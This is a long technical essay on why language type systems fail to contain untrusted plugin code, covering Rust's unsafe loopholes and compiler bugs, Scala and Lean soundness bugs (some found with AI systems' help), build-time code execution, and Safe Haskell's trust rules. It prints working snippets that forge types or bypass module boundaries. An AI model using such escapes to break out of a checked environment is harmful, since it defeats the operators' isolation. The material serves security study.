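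Proofs could cover every run of a program. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation began a public effort to verify the standard library, with cash rewards for completing parts of the work. One tool, Kani, searches for inputs that cause an error, though for many loops it checks only up to a chosen number of repetitions. Another, VeriFast, checks proofs that programmers write as annotations in the code. By 2025, contributors had verified parts of the library, including functions for durations and linked lists, but much of it still had no proof.

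### Sound code that reveals private data

Even a fully verified library might not protect a capability. *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* (Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that Rust promises only the absence of undefined behaviour. Safe code also respects private fields, but the paper calls this property "incidental" because unsafe code can break it and still be sound, as with the forged `FilePermission`.

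The researchers demonstrated the problem on Sesame, a system that some of them had built to enforce privacy rules in web applications. Sesame keeps sensitive data in a private field together with a policy that specifies who may see it. They wrote a library that uses `transmute` to serialize any type, including one with private fields. After they added a one-line annotation from this library to a homework-submission program, the program could write students' answers to its log, although the policy forbade it. Miri confirmed that the code was sound.

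Sesame already had a partial defence, which stores the data's address in scrambled form so that a serializer reads only a meaningless number. This defence had a twofold overhead in small benchmarks, and it does not stop code from replacing the policy with a more permissive one.

RedLeaf, an experimental operating system, relies on a different incidental property. Its parts share data through read-only references, so that if one crashes, the others can assume it left the data unchanged. But Rust's standard `RefCell` type lets code change data through such a reference. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler that removed a thread from a shared queue this way and then crashed. RedLeaf could not undo the change, and the thread never ran again. The team confirmed similar failures in seven systems, each caused by sound code with no unsafe block of its own.

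### Forbidding unsafe code

A Rust programmer can ban the keyword by putting one line at the top of a package:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
```

The compiler then rejects unsafe blocks, unsafe functions and implementations of unsafe traits in the package's source code. It also rejects attributes such as `no_mangle`, and nothing further down in the source can lift the ban. This helps honest authors check their own code, but a hostile author has several ways around it.

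The ban does not cover dependencies. A package that forbids unsafe code can call one that uses it, and nearly all do, if only through the standard library. A dependency's own ban may not be enforced. When Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles a package downloaded from the public repository, it makes the compiler ignore such bans, along with warnings, so that new compiler checks do not break old packages. A dishonest author could therefore publish a package that contains both the ban and an unsafe block.

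Macros, which generate code during compilation, are another gap because the compiler normally doesn't apply the ban to code from another package's macro. In the Sesame example, the dangerous `transmute` came from a macro, and Tiffany and colleagues think a developer would probably miss it unless they told the compiler to display the generated code.

Other dangerous features don't require the `unsafe` keyword. A contributor to *Regarding forbidding unsafe*, a discussion on Rust's developer forum, lists several. Safe code can start another program, and a package's build script can have a native library linked in. The contributor argues that banning all of these would remove many of Rust's features. If some packages were still allowed to use them, their authors would have to defend every public function against hostile callers as well as against memory errors.

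Searching the dependencies for unsafe code finds too much to review. In the Sesame program, Tiffany and colleagues counted 33,735 unsafe regions, 9,982 of them in code that the submission page could reach. Their prototype tool, Sniffer, follows calls from the protected type to the few operations that can expose its private fields. It reported twelve places, one of which was the real leak. A cooperative developer can check these by hand, but a server that runs strangers' code cannot trust those strangers to do so. For such servers, Tiffany and colleagues propose combining Sniffer with proofs or runtime checks.

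### What the 2024 edition made unsafe

Rust releases incompatible changes in editions, and each package chooses which edition it uses. The 2024 edition, released in February 2025, requires `unsafe` for several features that could previously cause undefined behaviour without it.

One group consists of attributes that affect the linker. Rust's *unsafe_attributes* (2022), the proposal for this change, uses `no_mangle` as its example. The attribute keeps a function's name unchanged so that C code can call it:

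```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub extern "C" fn malloc(_size: usize) -> usize { 1 }
```

`malloc` is also the name of C's memory allocation function. The linker may use this version instead, and C code that calls `malloc` will then get the useless address 1. In the 2024 edition, the author must write `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]`. The same rule applies to `export_name`, which gives an item any name the author chooses, and `link_section`, which sets where an item goes in the finished program.

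A block that declares foreign functions must now begin with `unsafe extern`, whereas previously only calls to those functions needed the `unsafe` keyword. Inside the block, a programmer can mark a harmless function, such as one that computes a square root, as safe to call.

The edition also made `set_var`, which changes an environment variable, an unsafe function. On many Unix systems, C code in another thread may be reading the same variables at the same time, and Rust cannot make it wait.

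A hostile author can avoid these requirements by choosing an older edition. A server that accepted plugins would have to require the new edition for the plugin and all its dependencies.

### Swift and C#

Swift 6.2, released in September 2025, added an optional strict memory-safety mode. In this mode the compiler warns about each operation that could break memory safety, such as using an unsafe pointer, unless the programmer writes `unsafe` in front of it. A team can turn these warnings into errors. As in Rust, a function that uses such operations internally can still present a safe interface.

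C# has had an `unsafe` keyword from the start, but mainly for code that uses pointers. A program can call the library method `Unsafe.As`, which treats an object as if it had another type, without using the keyword. Microsoft is redesigning the rules to work more like Rust's. Projects must opt into the new rules, which let an author mark a method as unsafe to call and then require every caller to use an unsafe block. Mentioning a pointer type will no longer require the keyword, because the danger lies in using the pointer. Deleting a file will remain a safe operation in C#, as it is in Rust.

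## Compiler bugs and routes outside the language

A compiler could reject every named escape hatch and still accept a program that breaks its types, because the type checker itself has bugs. A well-known Rust compiler bug, reported in May 2015 and still not fully fixed, gives code with no `unsafe` blocks the same power as `transmute`.

### A lifetime bug in Rust

Every Rust reference has a lifetime, the period during which it is valid. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) explains the notation, in which `&'a i32` is a reference with lifetime `'a` to an integer. The lifetime `'static` lasts for the whole run of the program. A program may treat a long-lived reference as a short-lived one, but never the reverse, because the value might disappear while the reference still looked valid.

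Rust works out some facts about lifetimes without being told. A reference to a reference, such as `&'a &'b ()`, makes sense only if the inner reference lasts at least as long as the outer one. When a function takes an argument of this type, the compiler therefore assumes that `'b` lasts at least as long as `'a`. Rust programmers call this an implied bound, and the bug lets code lose it. After Rust began to reject the first example in the bug report, a developer added this variant, shown here with different names:

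```rust
static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();

fn shorten<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T) -> &'a T { v }

fn extend<'c, T>(x: &'c T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'c T) -> &'static T = shorten;
    f(UNIT, x)
}
```

1. `shorten` ignores its first argument and returns its second with the lifetime `'a`. The compiler allows this because the first argument's type implies that `'b` lasts long enough.
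2. `extend` stores `shorten` in the variable `f`, in a version that takes a reference with the lifetime `'c` and returns one that lasts forever. In this version, the first argument should have the type `&'static &'c ()`, which makes sense only if `'c` also lasts forever.
3. A function that accepts short-lived references can stand in for one that accepts only long-lived references. The compiler uses this rule to give `f`'s first argument the type `&'static &'static ()`. That type is valid for any `'c`, so the condition on `'c` is gone.
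4. `UNIT` has the required type. The call compiles, and `x` comes back as a reference that supposedly lasts forever.

Once the value behind `x` is gone, the program may reuse its memory for something else, and reading through the old reference will treat the new contents as the old type. A plugin could use this to read its own string as a `FilePermission`, even in a package whose first line forbids unsafe code.

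Rust's developers have since fixed the bug for simple function pointers like `f`, but a variant with one more reference argument still works. A library called cve-rs uses the bug to produce buffer overflows and crashes entirely in safe Rust. The security advisory in Wiz's *RUSTSEC-2025-0028* calls the library a joke that nobody should use.

### Why known bugs stay open

The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known soundness bug in Rust's type system, explains that the obvious fixes would also reject correct programs that people already use. The fix for the lifetime bug has to wait for a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that works out which implementation of an interface applies to a type. After that, it needs a way to check implied conditions when the compiler chooses lifetimes for a function.

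Alden (2026), in *Rust's next-generation trait solver*, traces work on a replacement solver to 2015 and the present version to 2023. In August, the developers turned it on by default in Rust's nightly test builds. lcnr (2026), in *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, called it the largest single change to the compiler since its first release, and expected that removing the old solver would make it possible to fix the remaining unsoundness.

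According to the plan, these bugs have rarely if ever affected production systems. That should reassure someone who compiles only non-malicious code. But if the bugs stay open, one of them will probably become the basis of an exploit, also according to the plan.

Rust's issue tracker has a label for soundness problems, `I-unsound`, but labels alone do not give a reliable count. Sim and colleagues looked for soundness issues reported between January 2022 and September 2025. Filtering by label left 320 issues, which they read by hand and reduced to 23 distinct cases. They then added seven that an earlier study had found and their filter had missed. The 30 cases include fixed and open issues, and some that developers did not accept as bugs.

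Only some of the 30 bugs could corrupt memory, and those typically involved implied bounds or trait objects, which are values whose exact type is known only at run time. Others only made the compiler inconsistent. Most of the 30 had existed since Rust gained the affected feature. Many arose from the interaction of two features, as did GHC's bug 9562, which lets a program convert a value of any type to any other by combining type-level functions with modules that import each other.

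Automated testing has not helped much. Tools that generate Rust programs have often crashed the compiler, but an earlier study that Sim and colleagues cite found that they had not revealed any soundness bugs. Crashes are easy to detect, but a wrongly accepted program looks like a success unless the tool can independently check whether the compiler should have rejected it. Comparing versions of the compiler rarely helps, because they tend to share the same bugs. Miri can catch wrongly accepted programs that corrupt memory.

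### False evidence in Java and a lost capability in Scala

In 2016, Nada Amin and Ross Tate published short Java and Scala programs that use a value of any type as a value of any other type without a cast. Their Java program resembles the Rust bug. A Java type can require one type to be a subtype of another, so an object of that type is evidence that the relation holds. But `null` belongs to every such type, even one that requires integers to be strings. The program uses `null` as the evidence, and the compiler then lets it use an integer as a string.

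The Java virtual machine checks the value again at run time and throws an exception, which prevents memory corruption. It throws no such exception when a Scala type omits a capability.

Scala's experimental capture checker had such a bug. A user reported it in the forum thread *Capture leak when using varargs?* after writing a function that picks one of several computations at random. With the names changed, it reads:

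```scala
def pick[T](first: Rand ?=> T, others: (Rand ?=> T)*): Rand ?->{first} T =
  val options: Seq[Rand ?->{first, others*} T] = first +: others
  options(nextInt(options.length))
```

`Rand` is a source of random numbers, and `Rand ?=> T` is a computation that needs one. The star after the second argument's type lets callers pass any number of further computations. The function may return any of them, so its result may hold any of their capabilities, but the result type lists only those of `first`. The compiler should have rejected the function but accepted it. If one of the further computations could delete files, the result's type would not have shown it. Martin Odersky, Scala's designer, confirmed the bug and said the compiler would even have accepted a result type with no capabilities.

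Odersky corrected the rule that the checker applies to function calls. The user still saw the bug in a release candidate of Scala 3.8.0, but a nightly build from December 2025 rejected the function. The new error messages were confusing. When the result type left out `others*`, which stands for the capabilities of the later computations, the compiler complained that it was missing. When the user added it, the compiler complained that it leaked. Odersky said that both messages were correct but unhelpful, wrote a clearer warning, and supplied a signature that works:

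```scala
def pick[T, C^](first: Rand ?=> T, others: (Rand ?->{C} T)*): Rand ?->{first, C} T
```

Here `C` is a variable for a set of capabilities, which the compiler fills in at each call with all those the later computations hold. The `others*` version is unsafe because a caller might wrap the call in another function. The checker would then attribute to that wrapper only the capabilities of the list itself, which may have none, and not those of the list's elements. Odersky found this "admittedly very tricky" and wondered whether to drop the starred notation.

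The user found this hole by accident, in a three-line function that uses variable-length arguments, an everyday feature. Someone who searches for holes on purpose will probably find more.

Some surprises come from what the checker cannot express. The thread *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels* concerns `break`, which leaves a block of Scala code by throwing an exception. If the `break` is inside a `Try`, which catches exceptions, a block that should return 42 can return -1 without any warning, even though no capability is missing from a type. The poster wanted `Try` to be able to refuse code that can break out of a block, and one of the checker's developers replied that such exclusions were on the roadmap.

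### Bugs that AI systems found

The best-documented cases are in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type. The type `False` has no values, so a soundness bug that produces one makes every theorem provable. Every proof must pass the kernel, a small type checker at the core of Lean's trusted code.

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof relied on another kernel bug. If a type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the kernel could discard the parameter without checking it. The developers had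 a fix ready one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to extracts from their account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's author had only just fixed. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. A second checker still makes an attack harder, since the attacker needs a flaw in each, but this proof exploited flaws in both. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, responded, "This is going to keep happening" (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

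Lean 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three more soundness issues that adversarial testing with AI had found. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), OpenAI reported them, and one of its agents turned one of the three into two proofs of `False`. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The company had found the flaw, in a function that cuts up strings, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function is outside the kernel but still part of the code that Lean's users trust.

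AI systems have also found bugs in the later stages of compilers, which translate a program after the type checker has approved it. A bug there can make a correctly typed program behave differently from what its source code specifies. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) describes running 50 AI agents at a time to read the code of LLVM, which Rust's compiler uses to generate machine code. In one afternoon he spent more than $10,000 and collected hundreds of plausible bugs, whereas a few weeks of testing with randomly generated programs in January had found five. He had checked only a fraction of the hundreds when he wrote, and many were minor or mistaken. One serious bug allowed LLVM to split an indivisible memory write into two, so another thread might read a half-written value.

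*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used AI agents to audit Rust libraries that wrap foreign code, and found that several audits together uncovered more soundness bugs than any single audit.

None of these bugs was in the type checker of Rust, Haskell or Scala. But Lean's kernel is also a type checker, much smaller than theirs and built specifically to catch false proofs. Finding a soundness bug used to take rare expertise or luck, but it now depends increasingly on how much someone is willing to spend, and the price is falling. Days after his experiment, Lebar estimated very roughly that finding each serious bug cost a fifth as much with a newer model.

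### Starting another program

Even if a compiler has no bugs, its guarantees cover only the program it compiles. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* makes a similar point about formal proofs of safety, which apply to a model of how the program runs and don't cover anything the model leaves out.

Running another program is the clearest example of a route outside the language. Suppose the application gives its plugin a function for running commands. The function's type can record that the plugin may start a program, but not what that program will do. The new process normally has all the permissions of the user who runs the application, and it may be written in a language with no effect types.

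Odersky and colleagues rely on a list of permitted commands, but it is hard to tell from a command's name what effects it can have. Many everyday tools, including editors and build systems, can start other programs or take instructions from a configuration file, so allowing one of them may amount to allowing everything. A narrower interface would let the plugin request a single task, such as compressing a file, and leave trusted code to choose the program and its arguments.

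### Files that do more than store data

File access can also bypass the language's guarantees. Linux exposes a process's memory as a file, so code correctly typed as "may write files" can overwrite any value in the program, regardless of that value's type.

Writing ordinary files can have a similar effect. Shells run startup scripts, build tools follow instructions in project files, and many applications load whatever extensions they find in a certain folder. A plugin that can write to one of these places can get its own code run later, outside the checked program. The plugin's type will correctly show that it wrote a file, but not what that code does when it runs.

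### Code that runs during compilation

Effect types describe what a program does when it runs, so they don't cover what macros, build scripts and preprocessors do earlier, on the computer of whoever compiles the code. A Rust build script, for example, is a separate program that Cargo runs before it compiles the package. The script can normally do anything that the user who started the build can do, whatever types the finished package has.

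Terei and colleagues therefore treated safe compilation as a separate problem from the safe language. Terei and colleagues believed that a server could compile untrusted code safely with GHC if it disabled these features:

- Template Haskell, which runs Haskell code to generate parts of the program;
- quasiquotation, which runs a parser during compilation so that programmers can embed other notations in Haskell;
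- the `ANN` pragma, which attaches computed notes to pieces of code;
- the C preprocessor, which can read files that the author has no right to see;
- preprocessors that the user supplies, which carry the same risk.

Safe Haskell, as described in the paper of the same name, banned Template Haskell because it can access hidden constructors, but allowed the C preprocessor. A module could therefore follow every rule of the safe language and still read a private file while GHC compiled it.

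The list covers only GHC itself. A Haskell package can include its own build program, which has to read and write files. Terei and colleagues thought it would be difficult to compile such packages safely without an operating-system sandbox. They worried less about code that makes the compiler run forever, since a time limit can stop it.

Lean has the same problem, because building a Lean project runs programs in that project. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes checking an AI-written proof inside a sandbox, since malicious Lean code can run any command on the computer. Lean's notes on Hulin's bug play down its importance because the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

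### Limiting which files code can write

Safe Haskell does not restrict `IO`, so a program in the safe language can delete all of a user's files, as Terei and colleagues point out. They deliberately left file protection to each application's security policy, and designed the language so that programmers could build such policies on top of it.

In the plugin example, the function `pathOK` is the policy. If it approved every path, the plugin would still have the type `RIO ()` and compile, but it could overwrite the accounts file, a startup script or the application's own memory. An effect type for writing files limits the harm that code can do only if the trusted library behind it also limits which files the code can write.

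The policy should list the folders that the plugin may use, because nobody can list every file that some other program might treat as instructions. It also has to apply to the file that the application opens. `rioReadFile` and `rioWriteFile` check a file's name and then open the file, so a symbolic link with a permitted name could lead to a forbidden file, and another program could create the link between the two steps. cap-std's `Dir` type is designed to prevent this.

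## Safe Haskell: a checked subset and a chain of trust

A file policy such as `pathOK` is useful only if the plugin does only what its types allow. Safe Haskell, which GHC has included since version 7.2, is meant to guarantee this. The compiler restricts safe code to a subset of Haskell, and that code may import modules from outside the subset only if they satisfy the trust rules.

The trust rules are necessary because many harmless libraries use escape hatches internally. If safe code could import only other safe code, it would lose ByteString, memo tables and much of Haskell's standard library. Terei and colleagues took inspiration from Modula-3, a 1980s research language in which an unsafe module could offer a safe interface.

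### Five guarantees

Safe Haskell's designers list five guarantees for code in the safe language:

- **Type safety:** a program never uses a value as if it had another type.
- **Referential transparency:** pure functions are deterministic and have no side effects, though they may run forever or throw an exception.
- **Module encapsulation:** code can create or inspect the values of a hidden type only through the functions its module exports.
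- **Modular reasoning:** adding an import does not change the meaning of existing code that doesn't depend on it.
- **Semantic consistency:** an expression that compiles in both the safe language and full Haskell means the same in both.

The first three guarantees correspond to the premises of the plugin's safety argument. Modular reasoning protects the application, which must import the plugin to run it. Without this guarantee, the import alone could change what the application's own code does. All five guarantees depend on the trusted code being correct.

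### Why IO is still allowed

Safe Haskell leaves `IO` unrestricted because Terei and colleagues separate safety from security. Safety means that programmers can rely on types and module boundaries, which every application needs. A security policy defines what a particular program may do, so it varies by application. For example, a backup tool has to delete old files, which a calculator has no need to do.

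If the policy is left to a library such as `PluginAPI`, the application must never run a plain `IO` action supplied by the plugin, because such an action can write to any memory address and so void every other guarantee.

The designers tested this approach with GHCi Online, a website where strangers could run Haskell code. They enforced its policy with a six-line type called `NoIO`, which wraps `IO` but offers no operations that affect the outside world. Two existing services, LambdaBot and TryHaskell, filtered the text of programs and kept a list of permitted modules, which made their policies harder to change.

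### Safe, Trustworthy and Unsafe modules

Every Haskell module belongs to one of three classes, which its author can choose with a line at the top of the file:

| Class | Who vouches for it | What the module may contain |
|---|---|---|
| `Safe` | The compiler | Only the safe language and trusted imports |
| `Trustworthy` | The author | Almost anything, behind an interface that the author asserts is safe |
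| `Unsafe` | Nobody | Anything, but safe code cannot import it |

With `Trustworthy`, a module's author asserts that the module is safe to use, and GHC does not check that assertion. The person who compiles the program decides whether to believe it, so the trusted libraries may differ from one server to another.

If the author chooses no class, GHC infers `Safe` if the module would have compiled under that setting and `Unsafe` otherwise. It never infers `Trustworthy`. Inference lets safe code use libraries written without Safe Haskell in mind, but the inferred class can change without warning. According to GHC's manual, if a library gains one unsafe import, modules that rely on its inferred status will no longer compile as `Safe`.

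Inference can also expose a module that its author meant to keep private. Suppose the plugin library's author moves the `UnsafeRIO` constructor into an internal module that exports it for the library's own use. The module uses no unsafe features, so GHC infers that it is `Safe`, and a plugin that can import it can wrap any `IO` action. The author has to mark the module `Unsafe` to prevent this.

Terei and colleagues considered marking individual functions instead of modules. Programmers would not have had to split modules that mixed safe and unsafe functions, but the change to the language would have been larger, and Haskell programmers already tended to put unsafe functions in separate modules.

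### The trust rule

GHC trusts a module in either of two cases:

1. The module is `Safe`, and GHC trusts every module that it imports directly.
2. The module is `Trustworthy`, the user trusts the package that contains it, and GHC trusts every module that it imports with the keyword `safe`.

The rule is recursive, because checking a module means checking its imports, then their imports, and so on. The author of a `Trustworthy` module can choose which imports to vouch for. A plain `import N` makes the author responsible for how the module uses `N`, while `import safe N` leaves GHC to check whether the user trusts `N`.

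Terei and colleagues illustrate the rule with two packages, called P and Wuggle. Here a plugin has been added at the top, with its import of `PluginAPI` left out:

```haskell
{-# LANGUAGE Safe #-}
module Danger (runMe) where     -- the plugin
import M

{-# LANGUAGE Trustworthy #-}
module M where                  -- in package P
import System.IO.Unsafe
import safe Buggle

{-# LANGUAGE Safe #-}
module Buggle where             -- in package Wuggle
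import Prelude
```

Suppose the server trusts P and `base`, the package that contains the standard `Prelude` module. GHC then works down the chain:

1. `Danger` is `Safe`, so GHC checks its code for forbidden features and asks whether it can trust `M`.
2. `M` is `Trustworthy` and belongs to P, which the server trusts. `M` imports `System.IO.Unsafe`, the home of `unsafePerformIO`, without the keyword, so GHC accepts that import on the author's word.
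3. `M` imports `Buggle` with the keyword, so GHC has to check `Buggle` too. The compiler has already verified that `Buggle`'s code is in the safe language, which leaves its import of `Prelude`.
4. `Prelude` is `Trustworthy` and belongs to `base`. If its own safe imports pass the same test, GHC trusts it.
5. GHC therefore trusts `Buggle` and `M`, and it compiles the plugin.

The server has to trust P's author but not Wuggle's, because the compiler checked Wuggle's code. If someone finds a hole in `M`, the server can withdraw its trust from P, and any plugin that imports `M` will stop compiling. A plugin that tried to import `System.IO.Unsafe` directly would also fail to compile.

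### Package trust is off by default

GHC doesn't check whether the user trusts a package unless the user sets the `-fpackage-trust` flag. By default, it treats every package as trusted, so anyone can make their own module trusted by marking it `Trustworthy`.

The first release of Safe Haskell always checked package trust. When library authors added `Safe` to their modules, the libraries failed to compile for users who had not marked the right packages as trusted. Most of these users had no interest in Safe Haskell. Terei and colleagues made the check optional from GHC 7.4. They argue that this does not weaken the guarantee, because setting the flag when compiling the final program makes GHC check the whole chain again.

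A server that runs untrusted code has to set the flag. GHC's manual also recommends putting `-XSafe` on the command line, where it overrides anything in the source file. Otherwise the code's author could declare it `Trustworthy`.

### What the safe language forbids

Each of the four attacks on the `RIO` plugin runs into a different rule:

| Attack | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| Running an action with `unsafePerformIO` | Safe code cannot import the module that exports it |
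| Importing an impure C function as pure | Every foreign import must have an `IO` type |
| Giving `RIO` a false type description with `Typeable` | Only the compiler may write these descriptions |
| Finding the `UnsafeRIO` constructor with Template Haskell | The safe language disables Template Haskell |

These rules do not stop the record-update attack, in which the plugin replaces the contents of a harmless action. The library itself exports the field, and Safe Haskell enforces export lists as written.

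The 2012 design also banned Generalised Newtype Deriving, described below, and `RULES`, which lets a programmer tell GHC to replace one expression with another when it optimises. It restricted overlapping instances too. An instance defines how a type implements a set of functions, and when two instances fit, GHC can choose the more specific one.

GHC's manual shows how an import could exploit this. An application defines a function `op` that returns `"[a]"` for every list. It then imports an untrusted module with a special version of `op` for lists of integers, which returns `"[Int]"`. The import would change the result of the application's own call on a list of integers, so GHC refuses to compile that call.

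The list of rules has changed since 2012:

- Safe Haskell no longer needs a rule about `Typeable`, since GHC now rejects handwritten descriptions everywhere.
- Safe modules may contain `RULES`, but GHC ignores them. Rules from `Trustworthy` modules still apply.
- Authors may define overlapping instances freely. GHC instead checks each place where a program uses one.
- Programmers may not write their own instances of `Generic`, a class that describes the structure of a type, because a handwritten description could be wrong.
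- The safe language forbids annotations, which could be used to bypass its restrictions.
- It also forbids `DerivingVia` and the module `Data.Coerce`, for the same reason as Generalised Newtype Deriving.

### How much existing code qualified

When Terei and colleagues first applied the system to `base`, they marked 23 modules as `Safe` and 59 as `Trustworthy`, split five into safe and unsafe halves, and left three as `Unsafe`. About two thirds of the modules in Haskell's most basic library were thus trusted on their developers' word. That is unsurprising for such low-level code, but the safety of any program that uses those modules depends on the developers having been right.

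They then compiled the packages on Hackage. GHC inferred that 3,985 of the more than 14,000 modules (27%) were `Safe`. In a second test, they kept the restrictions on language extensions but let each package import anything, and 1,278 of 1,546 packages (83%) compiled.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one counts modules and the other whole packages, but the gap suggests that imports were a much bigger obstacle than forbidden features. A module with no dangerous code of its own was still `Unsafe` if it imported something that nobody had vouched for. This happened even with imports from `base`. To avoid breaking existing programs, the designers had kept the original versions of the five split modules, including one that provides `ST`. These still exported unsafe functions, so GHC classed any module that imported them as `Unsafe`. The designers expected the 27% to rise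 as they and other library authors moved such functions into separate modules.

The 268 packages that failed the second test did so for these reasons, and some had more than one:

| Cause | Packages | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Newtype Deriving | 146 | 54% |
| Template Haskell | 84 | 31% |
| Handwritten `Typeable` instances | 33 | 12% |
| Foreign imports without `IO` | 33 | 12% |

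The designers expected to lift the restriction behind the largest group once GHC's developers had fixed a bug in the feature.

### Generalised Newtype Deriving

A Haskell `newtype` gives an existing type a new name, which the type checker treats as a different type. If `Age` is a `newtype` around `Int`, for example, the type checker rejects code that uses a plain `Int` as an `Age`, although both look the same in memory. Generalised Newtype Deriving lets `Age` reuse functions written for `Int`, such as addition.

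In 2012, an attacker could use the feature to get past a module boundary, which is how Terei and colleagues added forbidden numbers to a list. Their module exports a type `MinList`, which holds a minimum and a list of numbers. The only way to add a number is `insertMinList`, which rejects anything that is not greater than the minimum. With the names changed, the attacker's code begins like this:

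```haskell
class Relabel t where
    relabel :: f t -> f Int

instance Relabel Int where
    relabel x = x

newtype Reversed = MkReversed Int deriving (Eq, Relabel)
```

Here `f` stands for any type that takes a parameter, such as a list. For `Int`, the function `relabel` has nothing to convert, so it returns its argument unchanged. The word `deriving` tells GHC to reuse that function for `Reversed`. The attacker now has a function that turns a `MinList Reversed` into a `MinList Int`, which nobody outside the module could have written by hand. The rest of the attack goes as follows:

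1. The attacker defines the order of `Reversed` as the opposite of the usual one, so that -5 counts as greater than 1.
2. The attacker creates a `MinList Reversed` with the minimum 1 and inserts several numbers. `insertMinList` accepts 0 and -5 and rejects 4.
3. `relabel` converts the result to a `MinList Int`. It now contains 0 and -5, although its minimum is 1.

The feature could also break type safety, because a programmer could combine it with type-level functions to write `unsafeCoerce` (GHC, *generalized newtype and type families is unsound*).

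GHC 7.8 closed the second hole with roles, which state whether a type's parameter may change to another type with the same representation. If an author declares the parameter of `MinList` to be "nominal", GHC rejects the conversion of a `MinList Reversed` into a `MinList Int`. Without that declaration, GHC normally infers the role from the type's definition and allows the conversion. Hiding the constructor was no longer enough to protect a type such as `MinList`, and many authors did not know that they had to add the declaration.

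Richard Eisenberg, a GHC developer, opened the issue *GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving is still not Safe* to settle whether the safe language should now allow the feature. He was confident that it was type-safe but worried about libraries without role declarations. Another developer pointed out that GHC already had a stricter check for safe code, which allowed a conversion only if the programmer could see all the constructors involved. That persuaded Eisenberg, and the developers allowed the feature.

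They soon found a gap, described in GHC's *Inferring Safe mode with GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving is wrong*. GHC applied the stricter check only to modules marked `Safe`. An unmarked module could use GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving (GND) to convert a hidden list of integers into a list of ages, and GHC would still infer that the module was `Safe`. A module marked `Safe` could then import it and use the converted list. Austin Seipp reversed the change, writing that "for now, we're making GND unsafe again".

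The ban is still in force, though the developers hope to find a better solution, according to GHC's manual. The ban has become more awkward since 2021, because GHC's default set of language features now includes Generalised Newtype Deriving. The release notes, *Version 9.2.1*, advise users of Safe Haskell to select the older Haskell2010 set explicitly.

### A dangerous extension that nobody had classified

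`DerivingVia` extends the same idea. It lets a programmer name any type with the same representation and reuse its functions, so it can cross module boundaries in the same way. But according to Hécate's message to GHC's developers, *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?* (2022), GHC did not treat it as unsafe until May 2021.

The delay arose because GHC defines the safe language by listing forbidden extensions and permitting everything else. Safe code can therefore use a dangerous new extension until somebody notices the danger and adds it to the list. Safety depends on developers remembering Safe Haskell whenever they add an extension to GHC, and on their judging the extension correctly. A list of permitted extensions would instead block harmless ones until someone had reviewed them, which would inconvenience programmers but not let an attacker in.

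### Bug 9562: unsafeCoerce in safe code

Forbidding features does not help if the type checker is wrong about the ones that remain. GHC's *Type families + hs-boot files = unsafeCoerce*, the report of bug 9562, shows how to build the universal cast from features that the safe language allows. These are the important lines:

```haskell
-- A.hs
type family F a b

-- B.hs
type instance F a b = b
oops :: F a b -> a -> b
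oops = const

-- D.hs
type instance F a b = a
unsafeCoerce :: a -> b
unsafeCoerce x = oops x x
```

`F` is a type family, a function that takes types and returns a type. `B` and `D` define it in contradictory ways:

1. In `B`, `F a b` means `b`. The function `oops` therefore takes a `b` and an `a` and must return a `b`. It uses `const`, which returns the first of its two arguments, so its definition is correct.
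2. In `D`, `F a b` means `a`. The same function now appears to take two values of type `a` and return a `b`.
3. `D` passes `x` to `oops` twice. `const` returns the first `x` unchanged, but its type is now `b`.

GHC rejects contradictory definitions when it checks them together. To keep them apart, the program uses a module `C`, which passes `oops` from `B` to `D`. `B` and `C` import each other, and GHC handles circular imports with a boot file, a short summary of one of the modules. The boot file for `B` gives the type of `oops` but omits the definition of `F`. If someone compiles the modules one at a time, GHC does not detect the contradiction.

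The example program casts the value `True` to an integer and prints 2882303761534249061. It still compiles when its main module is marked `Safe`. A plugin could use the same cast to turn `writeFile "accounts.db" ""` into an `RIO` action. The attack needs several modules, so a server could block this version by accepting only one file from each author.

Terei and colleagues wrote that developers should treat any bug that violates Safe Haskell's guarantees as a security bug. Bug 9562 has not received that kind of attention. In 2015, GHC's developers added a test for it, marked as expected to fail (*Add failing test for #9562*). In February 2017 the bug was still open with high priority, and Eisenberg (2017) found one proposed fix plausible. In April 2021 he cited the bug as evidence that GHC did not really keep `unsafeCoerce` out of safe code. GHC's issue tracker recorded no fix as of March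 2026, so the bug is probably still open.

Bertram Felgenhauer (2021) pointed to a second bug with a similar effect, number 19287. He considered such bugs terrible in any case, but noted that Safe Haskell makes them more serious. They affect most programmers only in strange code that nobody should write, but are potential security holes for a server that relies on the safe language.

### The 2021 proposal to remove it

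In *Safe Haskell?*, Eisenberg (April 2021) asked Haskell users whether anyone relied on the guarantees, and said that if no one did, he would probably propose removing the feature. GHC contained hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code to support it, which developers with limited time had to understand and maintain. It was also unclear which guarantees GHC provided, and the developers had recently answered questions about what should count as safe with "stabs in the dark".

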